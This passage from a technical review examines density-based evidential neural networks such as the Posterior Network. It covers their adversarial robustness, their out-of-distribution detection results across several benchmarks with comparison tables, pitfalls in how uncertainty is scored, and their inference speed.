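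A density-based head with a Gaussian mixture could use the same argument in its latent space if the encoder's maximum stretch, L, were known. An input change of length R would then move the code by at most L · R. For the ten residual blocks in the earlier example, the limit on L is 58, so a change of length 0.1 could move a code by 5.8, enough to cross from the far tail of a standard Gaussian to its centre. Such a certificate would need a much tighter limit on the encoder. It also could not separate inputs that feature collapse has given the same code.

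### What has changed since

Looking back on the study, Charpentier says that smoothing and adversarial training helped only slightly and that the problem is "still unsolved". Later work has made progress on some parts of the problem.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) studies a smoothed classifier that declines to answer when it is uncertain. It separates guarantees against attacks that raise uncertainty from guarantees against attacks that cause a wrong answer despite the option to decline. On CIFAR-10, the change to the input needed to cause a wrong answer was up to 20.93% larger than for models without that option.

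Adversarial training can also interfere with evidential losses. Pandey and colleagues found that adversarial training can become ineffective for evidential models, and that its effect depends strongly on the weight of the penalty for wrong evidence. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty score worse at ranking errors. A user who rejects uncertain predictions could then accept more of the model's confident mistakes.

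Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, which looks for the nearby image that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, then penalizes that change. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, the sum of the parameters changes by a factor of at most e^ρ and each class probability by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these factors are 1.11 and 1.22. On CIFAR-10, they report a better combination of accuracy and error ranking than earlier methods. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ρ is small for a new image. The method also uses a plain evidential head, so the result may not carry over to a head that also estimates density.

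Some evidential classifiers become less certain under attack. *AEGIS* (2026) reports higher entropy on every category of attacked images than on clean ones. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because Kopetzki and colleagues also found weak attacks easier to detect. If an attack doesn't target the entropy, high entropy under that attack is little evidence of how the classifier would behave in the worst case.

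Detectors for ordinary classifiers remain vulnerable too. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, 2026) point out that some detectors resist attacks that raise their score but not attacks that lower it, or the reverse. Their method takes the median score over noisy copies of an input, as in median smoothing, and measures how much the scores vary. Inputs with a high median get a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less, because scores for out-of-distribution images tend to be less stable. They report gains of up to 40 percentage points of AUROC over earlier methods under attack, but they measured these gains against particular attacks and did not certify them.

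## How well do these models detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

Density-based heads detect almost every input scaled far outside the training range, but their results on ordinary images are mixed. In tests by Charpentier and colleagues, these heads nearly matched ensembles on small photographs and beat a plain evidential model at regression. In a benchmark from November 2026, the Posterior Network did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better than guessing on ImageNet.

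### Handwritten digits

Charpentier and colleagues introduced the out-of-domain (OODom) test in the Posterior Network paper. They trained models on MNIST digits and tested them on images of Japanese characters and clothing, with pixel values at the normal scale and multiplied by 255. The table shows the AUC-PR with total evidence as the score and digits as the positive class.

| Model | Characters | Clothing | Characters × 255 | Clothing × 255 |
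|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 94.6% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Prior Network trained with noise | 53.8% | 72.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| Prior Network trained with clothing | 78.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 87.5% |

A score of 9% is possible only if digits made up at most about 17% of the test images, so guessing would score at most 17%. If digits made up 17%, a completely reversed ranking would score 9%. The Prior Network trained with noise therefore assigned more evidence to nearly all the scaled images than to real digits. Training with clothing gave perfect detection of clothing but did not help with scaled characters.

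### Small photographs

The Natural Posterior Network paper by Charpentier and colleagues compares several models trained on CIFAR-10. The table again shows the AUC-PR, using each model's measure of epistemic uncertainty as the score.

| Model | House numbers | Faces | OODom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 73.1% | 71.0% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 82.5% | 74.2% | 89.2% |
| Distilled network | 81.8% | 75.9% | 15.8% |
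| Prior Network trained with house numbers | 99.9% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Posterior Network | 79.2% | 75.8% | 92.3% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 77.8% | 76.9% | 94.9% |
| Ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks | 83.2% | 82.1% | 98.9% |

The ordinary ensemble detected house numbers better than either single density-based model. Both density-based models had higher average scores on OODom, but the ensemble's score there has a margin of ±7.6 points, so their lead is uncertain.

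The lead is much clearer when the score is the entropy of the mean prediction. The ensemble's AUC-PR on OODom then falls to 25.3%, while the Natural Posterior Network still reaches 93.7%. The distilled network's 15.8% implies that guessing scores at most 28% on this test, so the entropy of the ensemble's prediction was almost useless. The density therefore helps more when a user sees only the class probabilities than when the user also measures disagreement within the ensemble.

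Much of the Posterior Network's original advantage over dropout seems to have come from a weak dropout baseline. In the Posterior Network paper, where both models used a VGG16 encoder, dropout scored 53.6% and the Posterior Network 77.7% when the unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers. In the later paper, which used a different training setup, the scores were 73.1% and 79.2%, so the gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 6. Neither paper lists an ordinary softmax network among its baselines.

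The Posterior Network's detection score depends heavily on the encoder. When the unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers, Charpentier and colleagues obtained an AUC-PR of 57.7% with a small convolutional network, 67.1% with AlexNet, 77.7% with VGG16 and 72.3% with a residual network. The residual network was the most accurate classifier of the four, but VGG16 was better at detecting the unfamiliar inputs.

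### Measurements and regression

Charpentier and colleagues also trained models to predict bike rentals in summer and tested them on the other seasons. With a normal distribution as the target, the Natural Posterior Network detected winter data with an AUC-PR of 55.0%, compared with 42.5% for an ensemble and 17.2% for deep evidential regression. On OODom, the Natural Posterior Network scored 100% and deep evidential regression 35.0%.

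The ensemble also scored 100% on OODom, and dropout scored 99.99%. These scores are less surprising for regression than for classification, because each ReLU network continues along a straight line far from the data. Lines with different slopes move apart, so the variance between the predictions grows. Deep evidential regression has only one network, and its epistemic variance can shrink with distance.

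In a larger experiment, the network predicts the distance to the object at each pixel of indoor photographs from the NYU Depth data set. The table shows the AUC-PR for epistemic uncertainty.

| Model | Classrooms | Churches | Road scenes | OODom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 83.9% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Deep evidential regression | 70.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 56.4% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 89.1% | 90.6% | 93.2% | 100% |

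This is some of the best evidence for density-based heads because they also helped with real photographs at normal scale. The typical depth error was 29.7 cm, close to the 28.9 cm for deep evidential regression. The comparison did not include an ensemble, which would have required training several large networks.

In both regression experiments, the density-based head outperformed deep evidential regression by the widest margin on OODom, where the far-from-data theorem comes closest to applying. The margin was 65 percentage points for bike rentals and 44 for depth. A range check would also catch many of these inputs, so the large margins are little evidence that the head detects unfamiliar inputs within the normal range.

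The Sensorless Drive data are an exception to this pattern. For two classes of motor measurements left out of training, the Posterior Network reached an AUC-PR of 92.6% and the Natural Posterior Network 79.5%, while the ensemble reached 32.6%. On OODom, all three scored almost 100%. The theorem doesn't explain the gain on the left-out classes, because their measurements can lie close to the training data. The gain must come from the features and densities that the networks learned.

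### Density-aware evidential deep learning

Yoon and Kim fit Gaussians to the features after training and reported higher scores than the Posterior Network's on all four of their small-image tests. The table shows the AUC-PR when inputs are scored by the sum of their Dirichlet parameters. It includes I-EDL, a plain evidential model that uses Fisher information to weight the classes during training.

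| Model | MNIST against characters | MNIST against clothing | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 94.6% | 97.2% | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Evidential deep learning | 96.3% | 98.1% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| I-EDL | 98.3% | 98.9% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Density-aware model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

The two plain evidential models also beat the Posterior Network in every column, so a density model isn't necessary for good results on these tests. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Yoon and Kim copied the other models' scores from earlier papers. For example, the Posterior Network's scores for detecting house-number images come from a network trained on 60% of the CIFAR-10 images.

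Yoon and Kim's experiments better isolate the effect of the density. With the highest class probability as the score, adding the density raised the AUC-PR against house numbers from 80.4% to 85.0% in a network without spectral normalization. With spectral normalization, it raised the AUC-PR only from 84.5% to 85.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over ordinary evidential deep learning can therefore come from other changes to the network.

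They also tested the detection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred or noisy ones, again using the highest class probability. At the strongest of five levels of corruption, the density-aware model scored 77.7%, an ordinary softmax network 75.0% and evidential deep learning 70.2%. At the weakest level, the scores were 57.9%, 56.4% and 54.8%. At both levels, the density-aware model was only slightly better than the softmax network, and evidential deep learning was worse.

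### The 2026 benchmark

Hofman and colleagues ran more than 20 methods under a common procedure. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 with each method. The near-OOD images came from SSB-hard, which contains classes easily confused with those of ImageNet, and NINCO, a set checked by hand to exclude ImageNet objects. The far-OOD images were textures, along with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and four other collections as far-OOD sets.

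The table shows the AUROC, averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

| Model | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 68.1% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
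| Evidential deep learning | 73.5% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| Posterior Network | 54.7% | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| Natural Posterior Network | not tested | not tested | 25.6% | 22.0% |

On ImageNet, the Posterior Network had the lowest AUROC of all the methods for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Evidential deep learning scored higher, but still below the ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues see these results as further support for recent critiques of evidential models.

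The Natural Posterior Network scores far below 50% on CIFAR-10 because it assigned more evidence to the unfamiliar image than to the familiar one in about three quarters of the pairs. In the Natural Posterior Network paper, the same design detected images of house numbers much better than chance. The low scores may reflect a failure in training or implementation, and they are weak evidence about what a well-tuned version can do. But the 2023 design study also found reversed rankings, so the problem is not limited to this benchmark.

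Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which the inputs with the most uncertain predictions can be rejected. They measured accuracy on the remaining inputs at every rejection rate and averaged the results. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 92.7%, evidential deep learning 90.7% and the Posterior Network 87.9%. The score depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty ranking, so a low score can result from a weakness in either.

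A third task, active learning, tests whether a model can select the training examples that would improve it most. Each model started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and received 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The Posterior Network selected images by vacuity, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and averaged 79.5% accuracy over the rounds. This was no visible improvement on an ordinary network given randomly chosen images, which averaged 79.4%. An ensemble that selected images by its own epistemic uncertainty averaged 84.3%.

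### Was the benchmark fair to the Posterior Network?

The ImageNet settings probably put the Posterior Network at a disadvantage. Hofman and colleagues used six radial flows for each of the 1,000 classes, a 16-dimensional latent space and the original entropy weight of 10⁻⁵. A space of that size has room for 1,000 separate clusters, but it has too few dimensions to give each class its own perpendicular direction.

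The flat prior is also much stronger with 1,000 classes than with ten. If the correct class has evidence of 100 and the others have none, its probability is 101/110, or 92%, with ten classes, but 101/1,100, or 9%, with 1,000 classes. Reaching a probability of 50% requires evidence of 8 with ten classes and 998 with 1,000 classes.

The density makes this harder at the start of training. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so a class density shaped like a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions gives evidence of at most 0.0005. With the CIFAR-10 settings of 4,500 training images per class and six dimensions, the maximum is 18. The ImageNet network could still reach evidence of 998 at the centre of a class by shrinking its codes by a factor of about 2.5, but training would start where changes to the density hardly affect the loss. This could explain the poor result, but the calculation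 doesn't prove that it does.

More flexible flows might also have helped, since they greatly improved detection for a Natural Posterior Network trained on CIFAR-100 in the 2023 design study. The pre-trained encoder is less likely to have caused the problem, because pre-training improved detection in that study.

The settings are a less likely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. The benchmark used six latent dimensions, six radial flows per class and the same entropy weight as the original paper, but the Posterior Network still scored below an ordinary network on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Different training schedules could explain part of the gap, but a method meant to improve detection should at least match an ordinary network on the kind of data it was developed for.

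The benchmark therefore fairly tests what a user gets from the published method without much tuning, but not how well the best possible density-based head would do on ImageNet.

### Other detectors that use features

The results for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty suggest that density estimation itself is not the problem. This method trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to the classifier's features. It uses the density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues found that it detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than the ordinary network and nearly as well as the ensemble. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than the ordinary network on far-OOD images but almost ten percentage points worse on near-OOD ones.

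Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a density to the classifier's own features, while the Posterior Network compresses each image to 6 or 16 numbers. This compression may discard differences that would help detect unfamiliar inputs. A poor density fit also can't reduce the accuracy of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty.

No single feature-based detector performs best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared many detection scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image data sets. It sorted the out-of-distribution data sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

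For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best on near-OOD images. Scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the images grew less familiar. These include NNGuide, which uses nearby training examples, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. For vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector is lost when it is reconstructed from the main directions in the training data. The networks in this comparison had no evidential heads, so the results don't rank these scores directly against posterior networks.

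The same paper reports that the Mahalanobis distance was unstable on ImageNet until later work normalized the features. It also cites a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different procedures. No detector was best for all 56. A density-based head that performs poorly on one encoder may therefore do better with other features.

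However, the best detector for a new network may be partly predictable. *A Systematic Analysis* measured how tightly the training features cluster around their class means and how well these means align with the classifier's weights. Using eight such measurements from one type of network, a simple model could select a short list of good detectors for another type without any out-of-distribution data. The average performance gap between its selections and the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice.

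### Results on small images may not carry over

Most of the favourable results for posterior networks come from problems with 11 or fewer classes. With more classes, the flat prior has more influence, and a latent space large enough to separate the classes easily may be too large for a simple flow to model well.

Tuning is easier on small data sets. Charpentier and colleagues used a grid search to choose the flow type and latent dimension of the Natural Posterior Network. Hofman and colleagues report that one ImageNet run took about three hours even with a pre-trained encoder, compared with about half an hour for CIFAR-10. A search over many settings therefore takes far longer on ImageNet.

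The OOD sets also differ in difficulty. In the 2026 benchmark, the ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 94.8% against house numbers and 89.7% against photographs of places. The house-number score was its highest on any of the five OOD sets. On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 84.9% on NINCO but only 71.7% on SSB-hard, although both count as near-OOD. Testing only on house numbers may therefore overstate how well a detector works.

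### Scoring choices can change the result

Vacuity depends on the number of classes, so scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are comparable only if they are computed with the same number. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) shows that comparing scores computed with different numbers of classes can make a weak detector look strong.

McNamara studied language models with evidential heads that answer multiple-choice questions, training Llama 3 on one set of four-choice science questions and using another such set as the OOD data. The AUROC was 58.1% when both sets were counted as having four classes. It rose to 85.1% when McNamara added an empty fifth class to the OOD questions only, and to 92.6% with eight classes. The answers and the evidence for the original classes stayed the same.

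For example, suppose the Dirichlet parameters sum to 20 for a familiar question and 22 for an unfamiliar one. With four classes, the vacuities are 0.20 and 0.18, so the familiar question appears more uncertain. Adding an empty fifth class to only the unfamiliar question raises its sum by 1 and its vacuity to 5/23, or 0.22, which reverses the order. Adding the class to both questions gives vacuities of 0.24 and 0.22, so the familiar question still appears more uncertain.

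McNamara proves the general rule. Adding m empty classes to every input changes a vacuity u to

u · (K + m) / (K + m · u),

where K is the original number of classes. This expression always increases with u, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change.

This mismatch was present in the published code of several projects, which had copied a setting that gave two sets of science questions five classes, although 99.5% of the questions have four answers. After McNamara corrected the setting in one project's code, the AUROC of a standard evidential model on the easier set fell from 85.5% to 54.6%. On mathematics questions, which differ more from the training data, the corrected model still reached 91.8%. These AUROC values come from single training runs, so they are less certain than the effect of the class count.

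This mistake can't directly affect the image results above, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs whatever image it receives. But the choice of uncertainty measure can. Hofman and colleagues used two measures to detect images of house numbers with the same CIFAR-10 dropout networks. The measure that compares the entropies of the sampled predictions had an AUROC of 89.8%. The other, which depends on whether the samples agree on the most likely class, had only 63.3%, because it is exactly zero whenever they all agree.

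The credal wrapper in the benchmark table uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble but computes uncertainty from the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to each class. This change alone raised the AUROC for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 95.2%. Differences of two or three percentage points between methods may therefore come from how uncertainty is computed rather than from what the networks have learned.

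### Speed

The clearest practical advantage of density-based heads over ensembles is speed. Charpentier and colleagues measured the time to process 4,096 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card. The Natural Posterior Network took 76 milliseconds, compared with 362 for a five-member ensemble and 408 for dropout with five passes. For a batch of four depth images, the Natural Posterior Network took 137 milliseconds and the ensemble took 650. Deep evidential regression, which has no normalizing flow, took 130 milliseconds, so the flow added about 5% to the running time.

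An ensemble of five Natural Posterior Networks took 370 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, so its better detection requires the full running time of an ensemble. In the 2026 benchmark, training on ImageNet took about 3 hours for a single model and about 25 hours for an ensemble-based model.

But an ordinary classifier also needs only one pass, has no flow to evaluate, and detected unfamiliar images better than the Posterior Network in that benchmark. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer a density-based head over an ensemble, but not over an ordinary classifier with a simple uncertainty score.
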